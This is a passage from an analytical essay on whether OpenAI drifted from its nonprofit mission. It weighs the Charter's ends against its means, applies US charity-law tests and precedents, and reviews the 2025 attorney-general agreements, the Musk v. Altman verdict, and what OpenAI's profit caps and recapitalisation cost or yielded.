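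Not For Private Gain (2025) argued the opposite in an open letter to the two attorneys general that April, writing that "building AGI is not its mission". The letter quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The Charter supports this reading, because OpenAI promises there to attempt to build AGI directly but also to "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to achieve the same outcome. If another laboratory built AGI with OpenAI's help and everyone benefited, the mission as the Charter states it would be fulfilled. The 2020 certificate also supports this reading, because it uses the words "including by" to introduce AI research as one way of pursuing the purpose.

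Building AGI is therefore a means, so OpenAI cannot justify a change merely by showing that it kept the company competitive. Its lawyers went further and argued that if OpenAI did not raise more capital, companies with no charitable mission would overtake it, and a few powerful people could end up controlling AGI. This is the right kind of reason because it concerns who benefits. But it works only if humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead than with its rivals ahead, and the open letter replies that the main difference between them was OpenAI's nonprofit, which had a duty to humanity. If OpenAI raises money by weakening that duty, it also weakens the reason to want it ahead.

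If building AGI is only a means, the lower prominence of AGI in OpenAI's 2026 principles is not in itself mission drift.

### Nonprofit control

The open letter makes the best case that control was part of the purpose. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees as well as Hart and Zingales, the economists behind the theory of amoral drift. They argued that the founders feared what would happen if a company answerable to shareholders, such as Google, built AGI first. The founders therefore made their own pursuit of AGI subject to a legal duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. In their view, no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could not buy the same influence over AGI. The signatories compared the December 2024 plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other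 good causes. Chan Loui went further and wrote that the nonprofit's "primary purpose was to control how OpenAI did its AI development work".

OpenAI regards its structure as a means to its mission. According to its lawyers, the founders chose a charity because they believed it would be "the most effective vehicle" for the mission, and the organisation has since "evolved its structure" to keep pursuing it. The lawyers wrote this after OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, so they did not have to defend giving up that control.

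The test favours OpenAI here. If AGI arrived and benefited everyone after the nonprofit had sold its stake, the promised outcome would be complete. The founders wrote in 2015 that they believed "the goal and the structure are right", which treats the structure as separate from the goal. The nonprofit also had no company to control until 2019. Chan Loui's own article calls overseeing the company the nonprofit's "primary activity", and an activity can change while the purpose stays the same. The open letter describes the structure as "fundamental to achieving this purpose", which is how people usually describe an important means.

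The verb "ensure" gives the critics a stronger argument than any of these. If AGI turned out well by luck, OpenAI would not have ensured it. The mission belongs to the nonprofit, and a nonprofit with no power over AGI cannot ensure anything about it. So the end must include some influence over how AGI turns out. The nonprofit need not control a company, since the Charter allows OpenAI to succeed by helping others. But the December 2024 plan seems to fail even this looser standard, because it would have left the nonprofit with wealth but no say over AGI. The October 2025 arrangement meets the standard on paper, through the Foundation's powers over directors and model releases.

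Nonprofit control is a means, but OpenAI cannot drop it unless something else gives the nonprofit comparable influence. Whether the Foundation's narrower powers provide that influence depends on how it uses them.

### Nonprofit governance of AGI

Controlling a company is different from deciding what happens to AGI once it exists. In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, Altman listed the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. One was that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI gave up that arrangement in the recapitalisation.

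Not For Private Gain regards this governance as part of the end, and there is a good argument for that view. Whether AGI benefits all of humanity depends partly on who decides how to use it and who receives the proceeds. Brockman made much the same point in 2018, when he said OpenAI exists because of the questions of who owns the technology and who gets it, and answered that it "belongs to everyone". If people can use AGI only as customers, on terms a company sets, it may not fully belong to them.

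Still, neither version of the certificate reserves AGI for the nonprofit. Under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI might help another project build AGI first, and it would then count its mission as fulfilled even though the nonprofit didn't govern that AGI. Nonprofit governance is therefore not part of the mission, since the mission can succeed without it. The open letter also explains the value of nonprofit governance by what it would make possible, such as subsidised access to AGI or a transfer of control to a government body. Those are ways of spreading the benefits, and OpenAI might find others.

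Classifying this safeguard as a means does not clear OpenAI of blame. Altman cited it to Congress as a reason to trust the organisation, and it was gone two years later. A broken assurance can be serious without being mission drift, and it belongs in the assessment of disclosure and justification.

### Freedom from the need for financial return

The launch statement includes the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the sentence that sets the goal. This is the best evidence that they were part of the end, and OpenAI repeated them to the IRS until its return for 2023, four years after it first took investors' money. But in the next sentence of the statement, the founders wrote that, free from financial obligations, "we can better focus on a positive human impact". They seem to have valued the freedom for its effect on the research. The Charter is clearer, because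 it contains no such promise. If AGI benefited everyone, OpenAI would have achieved the Charter's end even if it had needed to earn a return along the way.

For an assessor who does use the launch statement, the important word is "need". OpenAI could sell products and remain free of that need as long as nobody could demand a profit. The 2023 investor agreement was consistent with this condition, warning investors that the company might never make a profit and was "under no obligation to do so". So the 2019 change, with its profit cap, left much of OpenAI's freedom from that need in place.

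OpenAI later gave up more of its freedom from financial obligations. In April 2025 it raised $40 billion. According to Chan Loui, the terms could force it to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Since October 2025 the company's directors have had to weigh shareholders' interests in every decision outside safety and security. Someone who relies on the launch statement should therefore look for drift in 2024 and 2025 rather than in 2019, when OpenAI stopped being a pure nonprofit.

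### Open publication

Of all the things a critic might want restored, openness depends most on the choice of text. The purpose clause of the 2015 certificate includes open-sourcing. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission" and that it had no plans to develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Judged by these texts, OpenAI would fall short of what it promised if it kept its technology closed, even if that technology benefited the public.

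But the promise always had exceptions. The nonprofit committed only to "seek" to open-source its work "when applicable", and its launch statement encouraged researchers to publish without requiring it. OpenAI wrote on an early web page about its mission that it expected to develop formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity's plans may change after its application as long as it reports the change, which OpenAI did. There is also a reason in principle not to treat openness as part of the end. An unconditional duty to publish would cover dangerous methods, and publishing those could harm the people OpenAI exists to benefit.

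In the Charter, OpenAI treats publication as a means and predicts that safety and security concerns will lead it to publish less. But on the early web page, it had promised not to "keep information private for private benefit". Whether secrecy counts as adaptation therefore depends on OpenAI's reason for it. Withholding a method because it could help someone build a weapon is consistent with both texts, but withholding it to stay ahead of competitors is consistent only if OpenAI can show that humanity gains from its lead.

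### Whether the mission is too broad to break

A sceptic may object that sorting ends from means achieves little when the end is as broad as benefiting all of humanity, because people can defend almost any conduct as serving it. OpenAI's arguments make this objection hard to dismiss. Its lawyers cited more than 500 million ChatGPT users as evidence that it was delivering on its mission. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) added that as many women as men use its tools, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. Altman linked building data centres to universal prosperity. All of this may be good for humanity, but, like revenue growth, it can't show whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission or just growing its business.

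Before the recapitalisation, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed that OpenAI define in the new company's founding documents what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The California agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission, but it does not require those definitions.

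Not For Private Gain thinks the Charter narrows the mission's meaning considerably. In its November 2025 statement, the campaign argued that recognising the Charter protects the mission from further dilution, because a promise to help a competitor makes sense only if the goal is a good outcome for humanity rather than a successful product. An assessor can test this argument by looking for conduct that each of the Charter's promises would rule out.

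Some of the promises do rule things out. OpenAI said it would always act to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit, and outsiders can check who holds shares and who votes on what. The Charter's duty to humanity is hard to reconcile with requiring directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most matters. Under the stop-and-assist clause, a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that another project will succeed within two years.

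Other promises are nearly as vague as the mission. OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it doesn't say how much concentration is undue. It also promises to do the research "required" to make AGI safe, but it decides how much is required. The promise to stay at the cutting edge is fairly specific, but it favours the commercial growth that critics complain about.

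Another weakness is that OpenAI describes the Charter as a "strategy" and as principles for executing the mission, so by its own account the promises are means that it may revise. The 2026 principles already omit the duty to humanity and the stop-and-assist clause. The closest they come is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. The Charter is still in place, but Not For Private Gain points out that the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's own certificate, which it is not.

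So the Charter narrows the mission without fixing its limits. In 2018, OpenAI judged that certain commitments would serve the mission, and it published them in the Charter so that others could hold it to them. When it abandons one, it should be able to explain what has changed since then and why humanity is at least as well off without that commitment. This makes the Charter useful in practice, because OpenAI can answer those questions, while nobody can answer the broader question of whether a particular decision benefits humanity. OpenAI's defenders can't rely on the breadth of the mission either, because if no conduct could count as abandoning it, OpenAI would deserve no credit for keeping it.

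## Apply the charity-law tests and read what officials decided

Charity law has its own tests for separating purpose from method, because a fund can outlast the conditions its founder knew. These tests are stricter than the ends-and-means question, and officials can enforce them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and a federal court heard Musk's lawsuit in 2026, but none of them decided whether OpenAI had drifted.

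### Changing the method and changing the purpose

Suppose a donor leaves money to treat polio in one city, using nurses who travel by bicycle. If the city grows too large to cover by bicycle, the trustees might ask a court to let them buy cars, which would change only the method. But if a vaccine wipes out polio there and they ask to treat another disease, they are asking to change the purpose. American courts use a different doctrine for each request.

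Equitable deviation lets a court change how a charity works without changing its purpose. The trustees must show that circumstances have arisen that the founder did not anticipate, and that following the original instructions would defeat or substantially impair that purpose.

Cy pres (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") lets a court change the purpose only if the original one has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable or, in many states, wasteful. Traditionally, the donor must also have had a general wish to do good rather than an interest in that one cause alone, though many states now presume this. The new purpose must be close to the old one. Once the city had no polio patients, the polio fund could go to another infectious disease, but until then the trustees could not switch to heart disease on the grounds that it kills more people.

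A sale to a for-profit owner can be enough to trigger cy pres. Nonprofit Issues' *For-Profit Hospital Cannot Receive Funds From Charitable Trust* describes an Ohio woman who left 40% of the residue of her estate to her community hospital. A for-profit company bought the hospital before she died. The hospital still existed under a new name, but it could not take the money, so a court had to find another use for the gift.

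The table applies the two doctrines to OpenAI's main changes.

| Change | What changed | What OpenAI would have to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | Method | Relying on donations would have substantially impaired the mission | Probably met |
| New purpose clause, 2020 | Purpose, in part | The 2015 purpose had failed | Doubtful |
| Plan of December 2024 | Purpose, in effect | The nonprofit could no longer do anything to ensure that AGI benefits everyone | Not met |
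| Recapitalisation, 2025 | Method, if the Foundation's powers work | Keeping the caps and full control would have substantially impaired the mission | Open |

OpenAI never asked a court to apply either doctrine, and it did not need to. Both developed around charitable trusts, while OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, whose directors can change its methods without a judge's permission. The results therefore show how much OpenAI would have to prove if an assessor held it to the standard trustees must meet, not how a court would have ruled.

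The 2019 change does well on the charity-law tests because donations had fallen far short of the pledges. The December 2024 plan is a poor fit because the nonprofit would have turned to other causes when its original purpose had, if anything, become more achievable, since its own company was one of the leading developers of AGI.

The recapitalisation is the difficult case. It is not enough that uncapped shares attract more money, because "substantially impair" means that the mission would have suffered badly without them. OpenAI can point to investors who made their funding conditional on a restructuring, but it had agreed to those conditions and so helped create the necessity it later relied on.

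Tax law did not force OpenAI to drop the caps either. The law professor Darryll Jones explains in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* that since 1998 a US charity has been able to share profits with private investors through a partnership, provided the charity stays free to put the public first. In practice, the law did not limit how much profit OpenAI's charity could pass on to investors. OpenAI therefore needs a reason other than tax for dropping the caps.

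### A hospital that wanted to run clinics

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a nonprofit had leased its Los Angeles hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year that later rose to $1 million. It planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city. California's attorney general objected that the nonprofit held its assets in order to run a hospital. The trial judge approved the lease, but the California Court of Appeal ruled against the nonprofit.

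The appeal judges began with the articles of incorporation, which correspond to OpenAI's certificate. The articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity", but the judges concluded that all of them depended on there being a hospital. The nonprofit's conduct supported this reading, because it had run a hospital continuously since 1927, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and raised money from the public for it. The judges were willing to assume that clinics were a desirable use of the money, but they decided the case on whether the articles authorised the new purpose. The nonprofit could keep its hospital, or give it up and hand its assets to the successors named in its articles, but it could not abandon the hospital and keep the assets.

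They relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), about a college that had taught osteopathy since 1914 and decided to teach conventional medicine instead. The attorney general saw no reason to sue, because the change would not harm the public interest. The Supreme Court of California called this test "clearly incorrect". The college could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them, however good the alternative.

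OpenAI's December 2024 plan looks a lot like the hospital lease, because in both a nonprofit would hand its main activity to a business and spend the proceeds on other good causes. Under these two California decisions, the value of those causes would not have been a defence, because a charity has to serve its own purpose, not just benefit the public.

*Queen of Angels* is a better guide to OpenAI's 2015 certificate than to its 2020 one. The hospital's articles named an activity, and anyone could see when it stopped. The 2015 certificate similarly included commitments to fund research and to seek to open-source technology, but the 2020 certificate names an outcome, that AGI benefits all of humanity, which OpenAI could pursue in many ways. If California's rule applies, money that OpenAI received before April 2020 may still be tied to the 2015 purpose, even though the certificate has since changed.

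At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). That argument works well against a donor who says he was personally promised something, but less well against a claim based on the certificate, because in California a charity's declared purpose binds its assets even if donors attached no conditions.

In the hospital case, the nonprofit had also agreed to pay a pension of $200 a month for every nun over 70 in the religious order connected with it, whether or not she had ever worked at the hospital. The order had asked for the pension in good faith, but the judges refused to allow the payments because the nonprofit did not owe the money. Good faith would not protect OpenAI's directors either if the nonprofit had given up its claim to profits above the caps for too little in return.

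### Delaware gives directors more room

*Oberly v. Kirby*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1991, concerned a family foundation run by Fred Kirby. He secretly made his wife and four children its voting members, and together they removed his siblings from the board. The case also concerned a disputed 1985 deal in which the foundation exchanged its shares in Alleghany, a company Kirby chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors at the time held large blocks of Alleghany stock.

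Delaware's attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which forbids nearly all deals in which trustees have a personal interest. The judges applied corporate law instead, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation has chosen its more flexible rules. Under those rules, courts do not second-guess a charity's directors just because a decision looks unwise. But the directors have a "special duty" to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets, and they have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to either. A deal in which directors have a personal interest can stand if independent directors approve it or a court finds it entirely fair. The foundation had exchanged its shares at market prices, and the judges upheld the deal.

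This standard is easier for OpenAI to meet. A critic would have to identify a definite threat to the mission, not just show that the old structure was better. The December 2024 plan is a strong candidate because it would have left the nonprofit with no say over AGI. The October 2025 arrangement is harder to attack because the Foundation kept substantial formal powers. A fair price would not settle the matter in either case. The Kirby foundation existed to invest money and give away the proceeds, so one portfolio of shares served it as well as another. OpenAI's nonprofit has a narrower purpose, and shares cannot replace influence over AGI.

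*Oberly* also bears on which text to use as a baseline. Kirby's father had written in a letter that he hoped later generations of the family would help manage the foundation. The judges gave the letter no legal weight because the certificate was clear without it. Under that approach, OpenAI's launch statement and the founders' emails would matter only where the certificate is ambiguous. The California judges held the hospital to what it had told the public, so Altman's assurance to the Senate that the nonprofit would govern AGI could count for more in California than in Delaware.

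In Delaware, who appoints a charity's board is usually a question of means, as long as the charity keeps its purpose. The US Department of Justice's *Presidential Appointment of the Board of Directors of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* (1982) concerns a law that made the broadcaster's funding depend on letting the president choose its directors. The department's lawyers thought Delaware's courts would probably allow the change because it would not undermine the broadcaster's public purposes. They were advising a federal agency, so their opinion is not neutral, but it supports treating nonprofit control as a means.

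Whether California's or Delaware's approach governs OpenAI is unsettled. OpenAI's lawyers noted the dispute in a May 2025 letter but set it aside. The restructuring agreements did not resolve it in general terms. They apply Delaware law to the directors' duties, while California continues to supervise the charitable assets held there.

### What the restructuring agreements require

OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed a six-page memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate statement the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments behind that statement, which overlap heavily with the conditions in the California memorandum.

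Both require OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit, and the company cannot change it without the Foundation's written approval. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice. During that time, the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and could go to court, but the memorandum does not expressly give it a veto.

A shared mission does not determine how much weight directors must give it. The agreements settle this for safety and security issues, where the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The rule's reach therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model with less testing plainly counts, setting subscription prices probably does not, and a military contract might. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said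 publicly how it interprets "safety and security issues." The campaign had earlier regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the mission and the company's commercial interests can also conflict.

The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it the right to approve the company's safety decisions, and it can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by citing a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

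The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors because it holds a special class of shares, called Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company also needs its approval to sell itself, issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that can vote in director elections. These rights make it hard for investors to take control without the Foundation's consent. But the Foundation's board may consent or give up the Class N shares, and most of the board's members have also been directors of the company.

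The agreements try to reduce this overlap. Delaware requires the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. California requires that, besides the committee's chair, at least one "current" Foundation director serve only on the Foundation's board. Under a literal reading, a new director could satisfy Delaware's condition but not California's. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

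OpenAI's commitment to the Charter is looser than its other commitments. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to "publish" the Charter, while Delaware's summary puts more emphasis on using it. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Yet California's list of actions that need the Foundation's approval includes changes to the company's governance guidelines but not changes to the Charter.

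Some of the less prominent terms could matter more. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It must also give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation therefore has a contractual way to get the expertise it would need to check the company's work. California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

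### What the attorneys general decided

Both attorneys general decided not to object to the recapitalisation. Neither announced a finding on whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose.

Jennings came closer to examining the substance. Her office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and one of its stated aims was to see that the nonprofit was treated fairly, financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". That claim is about what the new terms will achieve and doesn't cover how OpenAI had used its assets in the previous ten years.

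The memorandum is more cautious than Bonta's statement. The attorney general relied in it "expressly and solely" on information and representations from OpenAI, including a representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The decision not to object was made on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. The attorney general also reserved all rights, and both sides agreed that the terms would not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

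California had its own interests in the outcome. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention jobs, tax revenue and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to the state, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters there. These interests are unrelated to whether AGI benefits humanity. They are a reason to read the memorandum as a negotiated settlement rather than a judgement on OpenAI's conduct, though they don't show that Bonta's office neglected the mission.

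The decision not to object may still have legal force. Under *Oberly*, an attorney general who does not challenge a deal in which a charity's directors have an interest effectively ratifies it for the public. But in *Holt*, California's highest court let the case go forward even though the attorney general had declined to act. Official inaction does not show in either state that a charity stayed true to its purpose.

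The negotiations are more informative about the abandoned plan. According to Jennings, OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, then changed course after "engagement and prompting" from the two offices. OpenAI's announcement also credited those discussions. This is fairly good evidence that the December 2024 plan carried serious legal risk, and that the nonprofit stayed in control at least partly because of outside pressure.

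### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of using a charity to build a business for themselves. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

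By the end of the trial, the jury was considering claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Musk also claimed that Microsoft had aided the breach. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

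The jury heard three weeks of evidence, including testimony on the founders' motives and on Altman's dismissal in 2023. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on the verdict form.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so the cut-off was 5 August 2021. The American Bazaar gives cut-offs of August 2022 and November 2021 for the other two counts. OpenAI argued that Musk sued too late because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said the investment removed the caps on profit, although OpenAI's formal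 structure kept caps until October 2025. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide before the trial whether Musk had sued in time, because the answer depended on disputed facts.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict.

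William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, called the verdict a substantive decision and said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer, Molo, said the jury had made no finding on breach of charitable trust, which is correct. The verdict implies that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue years earlier, which weakens his claim that the change happened without his knowledge. But it does not imply that the change was faithful to the mission, because a defendant can argue that a claim is too old without admitting or disproving what it alleges.

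Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal has been reported. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks such findings can rarely be appealed because the rule on time limits is usually clear. Even a successful appeal on timing would normally only reopen the question of whether OpenAI had breached its trust.

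### How a legal result can differ from the truth about drift

Time limits on lawsuits are the clearest example. They exist because memories fade and people need to rely on settled arrangements. The date Musk filed his complaint doesn't affect whether OpenAI moved away from its purpose in 2019, so an assessor can look at evidence from any year.

Judicial deference is less obvious but affects more cases. Delaware's judges leave decisions within a charity's stated purpose to its directors, partly because courts are badly placed to run charities. A board could therefore make a series of lawful decisions that each put revenue slightly ahead of the mission. A court might not find any one of them a clear enough threat to stop, but together they could amount to drift.

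The law can also condemn conduct that doesn't harm a charity's purpose. Kirby's foundation was supposed to have at least three voting members, but for eleven years he was the only one. The Delaware judges said this clearly violated the certificate. Yet over his longer tenure, the foundation's assets grew from $15 million to $195 million, and its annual giving rose from $200,000 to $8 million. Similarly, the nonprofit had no right to stop running the hospital in favour of the clinics in Los Angeles, even though the clinics might have helped more sick people.

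Moral judgements can differ from both. The Delaware judges accepted that Kirby had deceived his siblings, and thought his conduct might well show "a lack of brotherly regard", but he owed his legal duties to the foundation, not to them. Musk could likewise have a fair complaint that OpenAI's founders misled him, but whether they did is a separate question from whether the company has served its mission faithfully.

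## Check whether OpenAI gave up revenue

Any company can easily say that its mission comes first, so the sacrifice test is whether it has ever accepted a real loss of revenue or speed that only its mission explains. Revenue is easier to measure than speed because accounts and fundraising terms include figures for some of what OpenAI stood to gain or lose.

### How to measure a sacrifice

A choice is evidence of OpenAI's commitment to its mission only if a firm seeking only profit would have chosen differently in the same position.

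The cost of a choice is the revenue a company could have expected from its best alternative, minus the revenue it could expect from what it did, less anything it gained in other ways:

Net cost = (expected revenue from the best alternative − expected revenue from the choice made) − gains in reputation, legal safety and spare computing capacity

Suppose an AI company decides not to release a video generator that it expects to earn $400 million next year. It can use the computers that would have run the generator to serve other customers, who will pay $250 million. It also avoids copyright lawsuits that would probably cost $100 million, and good publicity brings in business worth $80 million. These gains total $430 million, so the company comes out $30 million ahead, and a commercial firm would have made the same decision. But if the computers could earn only $50 million elsewhere, the gains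 would total $230 million. The company would then be $170 million worse off for not releasing the generator, and a commercial firm would have released it.

The figures have to be what the company expected when it made the decision, because withholding a product it expects to succeed is a sacrifice even if the product would have failed. The figures also have to cover a long enough period, because giving up revenue this year to earn more in five years is an investment. A positive net cost does not prove that the mission was the reason, since executives also turn down money through misjudgement or personal distaste. An assessor should therefore look for a reason that the company gave at the time and that fits its mission.

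### Costs that prove little and sacrifices nobody sees

OpenAI's losses don't show that it gave up revenue, because it was spending heavily to grow, as start-ups with no social mission often do. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its operating loss was about $21 billion, the figure Edwards (2026) used in Fortune's *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*. Zitron leads with a loss of $38.5 billion, which also includes a large accounting charge for changes in the value of investors' claims. Sales and marketing spending rose fivefold in a year, from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion, while revenue rose three and a half times.

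A company may also drop a product because it loses money and then cite safety, or accept a restriction that a regulator was about to impose anyway. Sometimes it gives something up to gain goodwill. In July 2026 OpenAI offered the US government 5% of its shares to win the Trump administration's support, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, those shares would be worth about $43 billion. An assessor would have to subtract the value of the political support from that amount before counting any of it as a sacrifice.

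The test can also miss real sacrifices. Companies rarely announce the products they decide against. If OpenAI's managers rejected a profitable feature because it would make users dependent on ChatGPT, outsiders might never hear of it. OpenAI could disclose such decisions in the annual progress report that the attorneys general require. In other cases the mission and the money favour the same choice, so the decision can't show which OpenAI ranks higher. A shortage of visible sacrifices is therefore weaker evidence of drift than a documented case of OpenAI choosing money at the mission's expense.

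### What the profit cap cost

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap, on its face the largest financial sacrifice it ever asked of its investors, applied only to very high returns. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. The table shows how the cap divided the proceeds of a $10 million first-round stake.

| What the stake would pay without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
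|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

The economist Luigi Zingales, who co-hosts the Chicago Booth Review podcast, called this an "almost infinite return".

The promise still had an expected cost, at least for anyone who believed OpenAI's forecasts. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. For an investor who saw a 1% chance of $10 million growing to $10 billion without the cap, the cap would remove $9 billion of that payout. That is an expected loss of $90 million, or nine times the investment. An investor who expected OpenAI to become an ordinary successful technology company would have put the loss near zero.

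The 100-times cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to set lower caps later, which would have taken effect sooner. But the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports, never confirmed by OpenAI, that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 250 times by 2030 and 1,540 times by 2040. An investor who was still below the cap in 2025, and whose stake then grew by less than 20% a year, would never have reached it.

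The caps almost certainly never reduced an investor's payout. OpenAI had operating losses of $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025, so it had no profits to distribute, and it abolished the caps in October 2025. Consistent with this, the nonprofit had only about $14 million in the bank at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

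But the cap probably made it harder to raise money. Investors with lower caps would have had reason to object even if they expected much smaller returns, and some investors may simply have disliked an unfamiliar structure. So Chan Loui overstated what their objection implies when arguing on the podcast that if investors cared about a limit of 100 times, "they must think that they can make lots more than a trillion dollars". Altman's letter of May 2025 gave a different reason for dropping the caps, that they suited a world with one dominant AGI project.

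Keeping the old arrangement would have been expensive. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in two funding rounds could demand back even more, $26.6 billion plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed nonprofit control by certain deadlines. OpenAI ended 2025 with a little under $25 billion in cash, so even losing SoftBank's $10 billion would have been a serious loss.

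OpenAI made two decisions under this pressure, and they should be judged differently. It risked up to $26.6 billion when it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. That would be strong evidence of commitment if the attorneys general had not been pressing for the same outcome. A commercial firm might well have made the same concession to two regulators who could sue to block its restructuring, and the completed restructuring secured SoftBank's full $30 billion anyway. OpenAI also removed the caps, giving up a promise to the public in return for easier fundraising. A commercial firm would have done that too, so the decision is not evidence of commitment under the sacrifice test. Whether it was also drift depends on what the nonprofit received in return and what OpenAI does with the money.

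### What the nonprofit received instead

The Foundation received 26% of the shares and the warrant, which pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of about 17% a year. Under the terms OpenAI has published, the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above the tenfold mark when the warrant expires. But the Foundation would apparently get nothing from the warrant if the price passed that mark in 2035 and fell below it by 2040.

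According to the tax filing, the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. They consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, which are apparently the warrant.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $2 trillion in total before the nonprofit received the rest. This figure is hypothetical because OpenAI never published the real one. The table compares the two claims but leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's small reported stake under the old structure, and any later dilution of its shares.

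| Total value to divide | Old claim: everything above the caps | New claim: 26% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

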